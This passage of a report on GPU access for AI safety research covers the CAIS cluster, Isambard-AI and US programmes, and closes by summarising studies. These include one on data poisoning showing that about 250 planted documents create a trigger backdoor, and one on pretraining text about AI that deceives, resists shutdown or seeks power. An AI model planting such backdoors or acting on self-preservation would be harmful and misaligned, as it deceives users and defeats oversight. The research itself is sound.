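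Researchers can also ask CAIS staff to make an exception by scheduling a job longer than 48 hours or raising the priority of one that isn't reaching the front of the queue. Staff decide case by case, so a large experiment needs a second approval after the one for the project itself. Demand is high in the weeks before conference deadlines, and CAIS warns that it may be unable to reserve GPUs in advance then, so a team with a big job may have to rely on the queue.

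Storage is a less obvious limit. Each user gets 500 GB by default and can apply for more, usually getting a decision within two or three days. Interpretability researchers who save the activations from every layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model need 260 terabytes per billion tokens, so 500 GB covers only about 2 million tokens. The same space holds four full training checkpoints of that model at 16 bytes per parameter.

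Popular open-weight models don't use up this space, because CAIS keeps shared copies of models such as Llama, Mistral and Pythia. Users can request additions, which staff usually process within a day, and CAIS removes models that nobody has used for 60 days. The shared copies save storage and downloads, and make commonly studied models slightly easier to study than others.

Slow storage also wasted some of the computing time. WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* describes GPUs standing idle because the cluster's earlier storage system couldn't deliver millions of small files fast enough. WEKA sells the replacement, so its claims of improvement deserve caution, but the problem is a familiar one. The idle time meant the cluster produced less than its full 2.2 million GPU-hours a year.

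### Who could apply, and how access narrowed

CAIS did not keep the open call in its original form for long. It told visitors to its undated form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that applications were closed. It also invited others to apply there, but explained that, because capacity was limited, the application was "primarily for professors". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second was probably left over from when the form was open.

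Despite the preference for professors, other people can take part. A professor can add students as collaborators, and Owain Evans, who runs a nonprofit research group, is an author on four of the papers that CAIS lists. But an independent researcher or a student without a willing supervisor had a poor chance of getting access. Of the 16 supported academics whose positions CAIS gave on its 2025 page, nine were assistant professors, the most junior professorial rank in the United States. Twelve of the 16 worked at American universities, and the others were in Cambridge, Zurich, Tübingen and South Korea.

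By September 2025, CAIS had limited new outside applications to Schmidt Sciences grantees. The topics Schmidt Sciences chose to fund therefore affected who could use the cluster, in addition to CAIS's own rules.

According to a May 2026 copy of the cluster's page, the cluster had shrunk further, to 80 GPUs, and was taking no new external applications. The copy comes from a third-party site, so it is weaker evidence than CAIS's own pages. If the figure is right, the cluster had lost 69 percent of its earlier 256 GPUs. Comparing four kinds of training data, with three repeats of each, would take twelve pretraining runs. At 46,000 A100-hours per run, they would use a quarter of the cluster's annual capacity with 256 GPUs and nearly four fifths with 80.

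The cluster still exists, and the Center for AI Safety featured it on its home page in November 2026. The center's *Getting Started* guide, online in July 2026, tells new users to have their principal investigator contact an administrator. This could mean that researchers can arrange access privately, or it could simply be how people join projects that already have access.

CAIS has cited limited capacity as its reason for preferring professors. Its 2025 page doesn't explain why access is restricted to Schmidt grantees, but the obvious explanation is that Schmidt Sciences was helping to pay. Cost is also a plausible reason for the smaller cluster. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile based on the charity's 2023 tax filing, lists $2.8 million for the cluster, presumably what CAIS spent on it that year. From February to December, 256 GPUs provide about 2.05 million GPU-hours, so the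 cost was roughly $1.37 per GPU-hour if every GPU was available throughout. Amazon's five-year price in Khandelwal's study works out higher, at about $1.86. At $1.37 per GPU-hour, 80 GPUs would cost just under $1 million a year, compared with about $3.1 million for 256.

The same profile lists $1.2 million for the charity's courses, fellowships and events for safety researchers. The cluster therefore cost more than twice as much as the rest of its work on building the field, which made it an obvious place to look for savings. It is unknown whether CAIS reduced the cluster for that reason.

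Good Ventures, a foundation, gave the charity $9.2 million of the $13 million in grants on record for 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles tax filings. Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million, and OpenAI's nonprofit gave about $333,000. None of these sums is specifically for the cluster. But a charity that rents GPUs must raise money for them every year, and relying heavily on one funder makes that riskier.

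### What the users studied

The 2025 page has 53 entries for research that the cluster supported, but CAIS describes the subject of only eight. Most of the others have only the authors' names. CAIS's two year-end newsletters give the titles of six more papers, bringing the number with a subject stated by CAIS to 14. The table lists each one once, under its main subject.

| Main subject | Described on the page | Titled in the newsletters | Total |
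|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks on a model's safeguards, and defences | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tests of ethical behaviour or trustworthiness | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Malware and flaws in software | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lie detection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| How models generalise from training text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removing knowledge from a model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If backdoors count as a robustness problem, as they often do, six of the 14 papers are about robustness, one of the two topics that CAIS favours. The two papers on malware and software flaws fit the systemic safety area of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, though they look out of place on a safety cluster. CAIS chose which papers to describe, probably those it thought most impressive or easiest to explain, so these 14 can't reliably show how common each topic was across the whole programme.

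None of the 14 papers in the sample is mainly about interpretability, the other favoured topic. The sample may be misleading here, because David Bau, whose group at Northeastern University studies the internal computations of neural networks, is an author on five of the 53 entries.

A few groups account for much of the list. Hendrycks is an author on eight entries and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, on six. Evans, Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz and Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue University have four each. Between them, these five and Bau appear on 30 of the 53 entries. So the choice of groups probably affected the topics as much as any written rule did. Zhang's group works on backdoors and Wagner's on computer security, and both subjects are well represented. Hendrycks's eight entries show that the cluster served CAIS's own research as well as that of outsiders.

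Several of the projects studied how people can bypass or remove the safeguards in language models. Others studied how models behave or how they work. Four papers from 2023 illustrate the range.

MACHIAVELLI, by Pan, Chan and colleagues, tests whether AI agents behave ethically while pursuing a goal. The agents play 134 text adventure games in which each choice changes the story. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes for harmful conduct, and they scored the agents on 13 measures of ethical behaviour, including deception and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to earn as many points as possible tended to behave worse. Instructing a language model agent to act morally could reduce the harm, usually with some loss of points. The games are fiction, so an agent's choices in them are only indirect evidence of how it would act with real tools and consequences.

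The lie detector by Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues uses yes-or-no follow-up questions, most of them unrelated to the suspected lie, and a simple statistical classifier to judge the answers. The researchers trained the classifier on one model that they had instructed to lie about factual questions, and it also worked on other models and on lies in different settings, such as a sales conversation. In these experiments the researchers knew which statements were lies because they had arranged for them. A model that had learned to deceive without being told to might answer the follow-up questions differently.

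Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a statement that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when asked about the person, but did no better than chance when asked who had composed the piece. The researchers named this failure the reversal curse. Real facts produced a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but given the parent it could name the celebrity in only 33 percent. The work is indirectly relevant to safety, because to predict what a model will do with dangerous or sensitive material in its training text, researchers need to know which conclusions it can and cannot draw from that text.

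Todd, Li and colleagues studied how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites, the model will usually give the opposite of the next word without being told the rule. The researchers recorded the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, and averaged them over many such prompts. They added the averages from a small number of these heads to get what they called a function vector. When they inserted this vector into the model's computation for a new word without examples, the model often still gave the opposite. This is good evidence that the vector encodes the task, because inserting it changed what the model did. The experiment requires access to the model's weights.

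None of these four projects involved pretraining a language model, as one would expect from the scheduler's settings. This is only weak evidence that the settings had an effect, because only about 13 percent of foundation model papers are about pretraining.

### How much the cluster added

CAIS reported 32 papers from the cluster by November 2023 and 77 more in 2024, for a total of 109 papers by about 350 researchers, with over 4,000 citations. The May 2026 copy of the page gives lower figures, about 100 papers and more than 150 researchers, possibly because CAIS changed what it counts, for example by leaving out inactive users. By either count, the output was large for 256 GPUs. With $2.8 million in spending and 36 papers published or under review in 2023, the cost was about $78,000 per paper, although some of those papers may have needed very little GPU time.

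These totals count papers whose authors used the cluster, including papers they would have written without it. CAIS finds the papers partly by asking users to acknowledge the cluster in their publications and to let it feature their work on its website. An acknowledgement doesn't show whether the GPU time was essential. The lie detector, for instance, relies mainly on short questions and answers, so its authors could probably have run much of the work through an API for a modest sum.

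CAIS surveyed its users in 2023 to measure the difference the cluster made. Of the labs that responded, 70 percent said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it significantly accelerated their work. CAIS didn't report how many labs responded. Those that did were receiving free GPU time and had good reason to want it to continue, so they were likely to praise the cluster. Because the survey used the phrase "in its current scope," the 70 percent could include teams that would have tested three models instead of six as well as teams that would have had to abandon their question.

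The survey would show more about the cluster's effect on topics if CAIS had asked what each lab would have studied without it. Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones would be better still, and CAIS knows who applied during the open call and what they proposed. If applicants who narrowly missed out studied the same questions with fewer GPUs, the cluster mostly made existing plans bigger or faster. If they moved to other questions, access affected which questions they studied. Without such a comparison, the cluster's list of papers doesn't show how much the free GPUs influenced topics, as opposed to CAIS's choice of researchers, many of whom already worked on the topics it wanted to support.

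## National supercomputers and how they share out time

Governments run much larger machines than any charity does, and researchers in every science can apply for time on them. An AI safety group therefore competes with chemists, climate modellers and medical researchers, and the people who judge its proposal may know little about AI safety.

Public machines usually share out time through calls for proposals. For each call, the funder sets aside GPU-hours, fixes a minimum and maximum request, and often lists the topics it prefers. Reviewers assess the proposals, and successful teams receive a fixed number of hours that expire on a set date. CAIS has no such quota and allocates time through a job queue. A fixed award makes a large experiment easier to plan, but the team has to predict its needs, and a failed run uses up hours the team may not get back.

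### Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public machine. It has 1,362 nodes with four GH200s each, or 5,448 GPUs in total, which could provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran continuously. It has 21 times as many GPUs as CAIS had at its largest, and nearly 70 times the combined peak speed. Each node has 384 GB of GPU memory, so even the compressed version of Kimi K2.5, at roughly 600 GB, needs two nodes.

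The UK government invested £225 million in Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, put the total cost above £300 million, including electricity and staff, over an expected five or six years of service. Dividing £300 million by the GPU-hours available in that time gives £1.05 to £1.26 per GPU-hour, or roughly $1.40 to $1.70. The CAIS cluster cost about as much per GPU-hour, but its GPUs were much slower. Isambard-AI's true cost per GPU-hour used must be somewhat higher, because no machine is busy all the time.

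The university proposed 3,000 GPUs in July 2023, but the government asked for the largest machine that the site's 5-megawatt power supply could run. Engineers built it in a car park, inside prefabricated units that look like shipping containers. A first phase of 168 GPUs served early users before the full system opened in July 2025, almost a year later than the government had planned.

AI safety was one of the original reasons for building Isambard-AI. The UK government announced the funding on 1 November 2023, as its AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, ministers promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, a state team studying the risks of advanced AI, priority access to the machine. The grant terms, reproduced in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*, include support for research on "frontier risk mitigation,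 particularly AI safety". They also cover research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies in general.

Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Even at full capacity, it could have provided an average of no more than 48,000 GPU-hours per project. Actual amounts varied widely. One team retrained an air-pollution model in two days on eight GPUs, using under 400 GPU-hours, while a company developing a blood test for dementia received a million.

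### What each route allows

Isambard-AI and a smaller machine in Cambridge make up the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The Cambridge machine was originally Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs. In October 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, updated the application guidance to replace Dawn with Zenith, built in partnership with AMD. Most AI research code is written for NVIDIA GPUs, which Isambard-AI uses, so it is the easier choice for a group without time to adapt its software.

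Researchers apply through a single website, but each route has its own limits. The table compares these limits with the earlier training example, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula gives 14,500 GPU-hours for that run, while Tice and colleagues reported about 20,000, including later training, for a slightly longer one.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Runs at 14,500 hours | Runs at 20,000 hours |
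|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 1.4 | 1 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 3.4–10 | 2.5–7.5 |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | 200,000–1 million | 6 months | 14–69 | 10–50 |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 3.4–97 | 2.5–70 |

Gateway is the entry route for university researchers, and it accepts applications all year. Spread evenly over three months, 10,000 GPU-hours equals 4.6 GPUs running continuously, hardly more than the four a typical academic already has. The advantage is that the team can use many GPUs at once. For example, it could use 256 of them for 39 hours and spend the rest of the three months on analysis.

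A team that has used over 90 percent of its Gateway award can ask once for another 50 percent, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. This would bring the total to 15,000 GPU-hours, just enough for the estimated needs of the training example but less than the 20,000 that a real run took. Adding a late stage of training to an existing model takes much less, about 160 GPU-hours per model including assistant training, so a basic Gateway award is enough for about sixty models. Twelve midtraining runs of 50 billion tokens would need about 15,600 GPU-hours, slightly more than a Gateway award with its top-up.

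Rapid Access offers enough for one full run, but UKRI restricts it to small and medium-sized businesses developing AI products. University groups therefore have no call that fits an experiment needing between 15,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, such as a single pretraining run, which is too big for Gateway and too small for the larger calls. A group could apply to Gateway several times, since UKRI sets no limit, but each application has to stand alone as a project. It could also add more models and repeats until the plan reaches 50,000 hours, which might well improve the science.

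The larger calls offer enough time for a full comparison of training data. Testing four kinds of data with three repeats each would take 240,000 GPU-hours, which is more than Innovator allowed but well within the limits of AI for Science and open access. Open-access projects also have up to a year to use their hours, which suits slow work better than the four-month reviews at CAIS.

Few projects can be that large, however. The open-access call had a budget of about 8 million GPU-hours, or 17 percent of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. That would cover 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum. AI for Science also had 8 million, according to UKRI, and Innovator had 2 million. Those two budgets also covered time on Dawn.

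Permanent academics at the University of Bristol can apply separately for time from a share that the university controls. The standard award is 1,000 node-hours, or 4,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node, and BriCS also lists up to five top-ups of 500 node-hours each. The award and all five top-ups total 14,000 GPU-hours, almost enough for the training example, which gives lecturers in Bristol a route to a sizeable experiment that lecturers elsewhere lack.

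### How UKRI chooses between proposals

The University of Bristol, which operates Isambard-AI, says that every call for time in the machine's first year attracted more demand than the machine could meet. The university gives no applicant numbers, and it benefits from showing that the machine is popular. Demand for something free is also a poor measure of need. Still, the claim is easy to believe given the size of the budgets, and it means that the selection rules matter.

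A member of the delivery team quickly reviews each Gateway application, considering how novel the use of AI is, what the project will produce, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. UKRI aims to make awards every two weeks and to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. When there are too many good proposals, UKRI chooses partly at random and gives priority to people who have not used the machines before.

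Larger projects go through distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another. The UK government's *AI open access call* requires each applicant to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who misses the deadline loses their chance of an award. UKRI assigns the proposals so that nobody can improve their ranking by marking down a rival. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier receives time first, by lottery if necessary, and proposals in the middle tier may receive what is left, partly by lottery.

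There is a good case for using a lottery at this stage. Reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but they are much less reliable at ranking two strong ones, and the applicant's reputation may decide a close call. A random draw among good proposals avoids this with little loss of quality. However, a team can't rely on getting time, however good its plan, which matters most for groups that need to hire or schedule other work around the award.

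Review by fellow applicants is a bigger problem for unusual topics. In a call aimed at scientific discovery, many applicants will work on materials, medicine or fusion. Unless UKRI matches reviewers to subjects, a proposal about deceptive behaviour in language models could go to five people who have never read a paper on it. They can judge whether the plan is clear and the request reasonable, but may struggle to judge whether the question is important.

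Another criterion favours people who already have GPUs. Open-access applicants must show that they have used GPU computing before and explain why their research can't progress without more of it. This helps keep hours from going to teams that would waste them, and Gateway gives newcomers a way to gain the experience. In its guidance for Innovator, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI expected applicants to have already used a smaller award. If they hadn't, UKRI treated their first month as a trial and held back most of their hours until they had shown that their work could run at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours.

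Seniority matters less than at CAIS. A Gateway project leader needs only an employment contract that lasts longer than the project, so a postdoctoral researcher can apply without a professor. Academic leaders of Innovator and open-access projects must be lecturers or equivalent.

Once a project has started, the Bristol centre has less freedom to help it than CAIS, whose staff can make exceptions. BriCS's *Applying for Access* says the centre can extend a project or add hours only under the university's own scheme. Teams on other schemes have to go back to the body that awarded their time. UKRI and its parent department can also pause larger projects for high-priority work or an urgent national need, although they promise as much notice as possible.

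### How the calls set topics

The government's calls for Isambard-AI have differed in the subjects they asked for:

| Call | Topics it named |
|---|---|
| Early access, January 2025 | AI models for particular sciences; AI systems that do research; basic AI research, with safety and new model designs as examples |
| Sovereign AI launch, June 2025 | Fundamental AI research, especially embodied AI (such as robots); biosciences; materials discovery; defence and national security |
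| AI for Science, November 2025 | Materials; nuclear fusion; medical research; engineering biology; quantum technologies; AI-driven scientific discovery |
| AI open access, 2026 | The same six areas as AI for Science |
| Gateway, all year | New algorithms, including ones that resist attacks and explain their decisions; AI-assisted research; data collection and production |

Only the first of these, UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025), mentions AI safety by name. It offered time while engineers were still testing the system. The Gateway topics include two subjects that CAIS also favoured, resistance to attacks and explaining how a model reaches a decision. No call that offered 200,000 GPU-hours or more lists either subject. Safety researchers who follow the published topics will therefore find the closest match under Gateway, which makes the smallest awards.

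Safety projects could still qualify for the larger calls. In the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), "fundamental AI research" could include a study of how models acquire goals, and work on preventing cyberattacks might fit under national security. The open-access call included new algorithms and software under AI for scientific discovery. But both calls had fit with the priority areas as a criterion, so safety researchers, unlike fusion scientists, had to argue that their work belonged in one of them.

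The call's wording could change what a group studies as well as how it writes its application. A study of why language models deceive their users fits none of the six science areas very well. A study of AI research assistants that fabricate experimental results fits AI for scientific discovery much better, and it tests some of the same behaviour. A group that wants to do the first study but needs 200,000 GPU-hours has a good reason to propose the second. The second study might be just as valuable, but the group would have chosen it partly because of the call.

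Providers can differ widely on what deserves free computing time. For Innovator, UKRI said it wanted projects that would "expand AI capabilities", while CAIS excludes work that improves general capabilities. A public funder has good reasons for UKRI's choice, since it wants economic growth and new treatments as well as safe AI. But a method that makes models both safer and more useful would have been more likely to qualify for Innovator than for the CAIS programme, if the CAIS rule were read strictly.

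A short application window can also limit who applies. The Sovereign AI launch call was open from 30 June to 7 July 2025, which favoured groups that had already planned an experiment. Applicants also had to show that their organisation was held back by a lack of computing power rather than a lack of expertise. A call with this criterion will mostly attract groups that are short of computing power, unlike the typical researcher in CSET's survey, so demand for it is poor evidence about researchers in general.

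The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) launched AI for Science and gave researchers a month to apply. The government described it as the first in a series of research calls and took its priorities from a national strategy for using AI in science. Policymakers therefore chose the topics before any researcher applied, and peer reviewers could only choose among proposals that responded to those topics.

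### The separate route for safety projects

Safety research can also get onto Isambard-AI through the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The machine's operators planned for the institute as a user in its own right from the start. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that must be open to academics and also support the institute's mission. A slide from STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) lists the institute as a source of allocations alongside the public schemes and the host organisations' shares.

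The institute can pass this access on to outside researchers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper from Geodesic Research, acknowledges the institute for granting access to Isambard. The University of Bristol's ten featured projects from the first year include two on AI safety, one about training text that describes AI and one about poisoned training data, and the institute took part in both. This suggests that the institute was behind the most prominent safety projects, though the university's selection of success stories can't show what share of all safety projects came through the institute.

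The awards can be large. Geodesic valued its time for the first quarter of 2026 at about $500,000. If it used the price in *Alignment Pretraining*, $1.75 per GPU-hour, the award was roughly 286,000 GPU-hours. That equals about 29 Gateway awards, or nearly twice the Innovator maximum, and would cover the full twelve-run comparison.

Through this route, safety researchers could still use the machine even though the large public calls left out their subject. The government may have seen little need to include safety in those calls when it already had a separate allocation of time. The institute's specialist staff are also better placed than a random group of applicants to judge a safety experiment, and they can support work that fits none of the priority areas.

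The drawback is that one organisation, the AI Security Institute, has a great deal of influence over which safety questions receive large amounts of public computing time in Britain. The Bristol centre tells prospective Isambard-AI users to apply through UKRI, the Sovereign AI programme for start-ups, or the university's own scheme, and does not list the institute as an option. Researchers can apply for funding from the institute's Alignment Project, which the institute says can include cloud computing and API credits, but to get time on Isambard-AI through the institute, they seem to need an existing relationship with it. A group without one, or with a question that doesn't interest the institute, has to apply through the public calls.

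Alam and colleagues explain that the institute's work requires the machine to meet government cybersecurity rules, so users log in with credentials that soon expire, and administrators can cut off a suspicious user immediately. The machine handles only information classified as "Official", the lowest of the government's three levels, so safety research that draws on secret material, such as some work on weapons, has to run elsewhere.

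### The United States

American academics get time on national supercomputers mostly through ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme. It allocates 55 computing resources and had served researchers at 2,082 institutions in 208 fields of science by June 2026, according to ACCESS's *Impact*. In an average month, more than 4,000 researchers run jobs for over 2,000 projects.

ACCESS offers several sizes of allocation, as Allen and Taufer describe. A researcher starting a first project can make a small request and get a quick decision, while large requests go through competitive review. As in Britain, this lets researchers try out their software before requesting a lot of time.

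AI researchers are a growing part of the competition for these machines. ACCESS reports that AI-related project activity has grown by 900 percent, to ten times its initial level, since the program began in September 2022. Without the starting number, it is hard to tell what share of the total this is, and the category presumably includes many scientists who use AI as a tool. Still, a safety group that wants GPUs is competing with far more people than it would have been four years ago.

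From 2014 to 2023, the leading research universities accounted for about 71 percent of the users of national machines and roughly three quarters of the computing time. The average user at a leading university therefore received only about a quarter more time than the average user elsewhere. The bigger difference was in who became a user at all, so simpler forms or larger awards for existing users would do little to reduce the imbalance unless they also brought in researchers from other institutions.

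The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant specifically for AI research and education. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, following an executive order by President Biden on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The first call for research proposals shared that theme, inviting work on testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret, defending them against attacks, and aligning them with human values. These topics are close to the ones CAIS lists as favoured. Later calls also covered AI applied to other subjects, such as health care and the environment.

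The first NAIRR call shows that a public programme can favour safety as easily as fusion or materials. Its priorities also depend on the government of the day. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the pilot, although the pilot continued. A safety group that planned its research around the first call's theme could not count on the next call having the same priorities.

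The pilot reached about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years, fewer than the number of projects Isambard-AI served in one year. The comparison is loose, since some of the American awards were for teaching and an award could be any size, but it suggests that the pilot was small for a country with several times as many researchers as the UK.

American arrangements are changing. Allen and Taufer report that NSF awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the project, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. They will first work out how a permanent national resource will operate. The NSF award that supports ACCESS is due to end in 2027. NSF could replace or extend it, but a researcher planning a three-year project can't yet know which programme will provide computing time in the final year, or under what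 rules.

Safety is also a stated purpose of CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California plans to create. The state's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, set up a consortium to design a cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", with a report due by 1 January 2027. That description is broad enough that it could cover almost any legitimate AI project. Whether safety researchers benefit will depend on practical decisions, such as who reviews proposals and whether the state reserves hours for their work.

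## Safety experiments that train models from scratch on public machines

Pretraining a model from scratch lets researchers control all of its training data, but it takes more computing time than most university groups have. Between August 2025 and January 2026, teams that included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute published three studies that used this method. The studies covered text about AI systems that misbehave, documents that an attacker plants in the training data, and dangerous knowledge of biology. All three teams acknowledged computing time on Isambard, but probably only one of them used it for pretraining.

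### Text about AI systems that misbehave

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on this material to predict how an assistant behaves. In 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this worry self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues, a team of six that included three people at Geodesic Research, tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

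One model was trained without documents that mention AI or portray other non-human minds as evil. These made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents and were replaced with repeats of the rest. Two other models were trained on all the original documents plus artificial ones, which made up about 1 percent of their training text. The artificial documents were news stories, research papers and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and either behaves well or misbehaves. A fourth model was trained on the unaltered original text.

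Each test question offers two actions, and the misaligned one would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. An Anthropic model wrote some of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and others from a textbook. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article and podcast questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions can be used to test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

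The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, before any training as an assistant.

| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the model with bad examples may have had no preference. The model trained on almost no text about AI provides stronger evidence that ordinary text does harm, because it chose the misaligned action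 less often than the ordinary model on both sets of questions. But each result comes from a single training run.

Tice and colleagues then trained all the models as assistants in the same way. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action on 9 percent of the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Bad examples present throughout pretraining did no lasting harm, and the model trained on them ended up better than the ordinary one. Bad examples added only late in training did have a lasting effect.

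This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the good examples. The safety material in the assistant training dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the artificial documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, the subjects of the test. A developer whose assistant training already covers those subjects might gain less from changing the pretraining text.

The good examples also lowered the model's average score on seven general tests from 49 to 45 percent. Most of the loss came from two tests. The model's score fell from 85 to 74 percent on school science questions and from 66 to 55 percent on everyday physical reasoning. Adding the examples late reduced the average loss to two points, although scores on a broad test of knowledge fell from 53 to 47 percent. Tice and colleagues call the overall loss minimal. An 11-point loss in basic science would worry most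 developers, though it could be partly chance.

However, the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, as Kyle O'Brien, who leads this line of work at Geodesic, confirms. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, can make it misbehave much more widely.

The most serious challenge came from OpenAI. Tice and colleagues had not tested their models after reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to teach models to reason. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported such a test. The researchers took a model about the size of the company's o4-mini after ordinary pretraining and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Geodesic's documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. They then used reinforcement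 learning to train all three to reason, but left out safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

On Geodesic's own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad documents behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than how the AI in them behaved.

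These results make it doubtful that the method would do much for a commercial model if added late. They don't show whether it would work from the start of pretraining, because OpenAI's model had already been trained on the usual discussion of AI before the new documents were added. OpenAI also acknowledges that it may have used too few documents or added them too late. The University of Bristol lists OpenAI's use of the documents among the project's successes but doesn't mention what OpenAI found.

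Adding documents late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a smaller experiment could have answered much of the question about adding text, though not the one about removing it. The late additions were 500 million tokens out of roughly 550 billion, which is probably the source of the university's figure of 0.1 percent for the amount needed. Using a smaller model would have been risky, because even at 6.9 billion parameters the ordinary model's answers were close to chance.

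A company could easily have run this experiment, and OpenAI showed that a company will sometimes publish a disappointing result. OpenAI was able to run its test because Tice and colleagues had released their documents and questions. In a post about its plans, Geodesic Research says that Anthropic's related work, *Teaching Claude Why*, doesn't give enough detail for others to replicate it. If no outside group had done this experiment, the basic finding might still have been published, but other researchers would have had less material to check it with.

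### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so anyone who can publish online might get text into a future model's training data. In a data-poisoning attack, someone does this to change how the model behaves. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, used a share of 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents.

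*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text. They ran every combination with three random seeds, whereas Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs.

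About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If an attacker had needed the same share at every size, the 13-billion-parameter model would have required about 5,400 documents. The results are therefore strong evidence against the old assumption that the share must stay constant, at least for this kind of backdoor.

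The backdoor in these experiments was a harmless one that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger, which the researchers could measure without further training. Anthropic, whose staff worked on the study with the Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as getting around a model's safeguards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

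The team also ran experiments that needed less compute. In one set, they took a published checkpoint of the open model Pythia 6.9B from halfway through its training and trained it for 300 more steps, about a five-hundredth of a full run. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Again the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the text, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. In another set, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and, through its API, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the amount of clean text for Llama grew a hundredfold.

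These short experiments supported the same conclusion, but none could show how poisoning during pretraining changes with model size. The next table gives the estimated cost of the 72 full runs, based on the training-cost formula and the assumption that H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Models | GPU-hours per model | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
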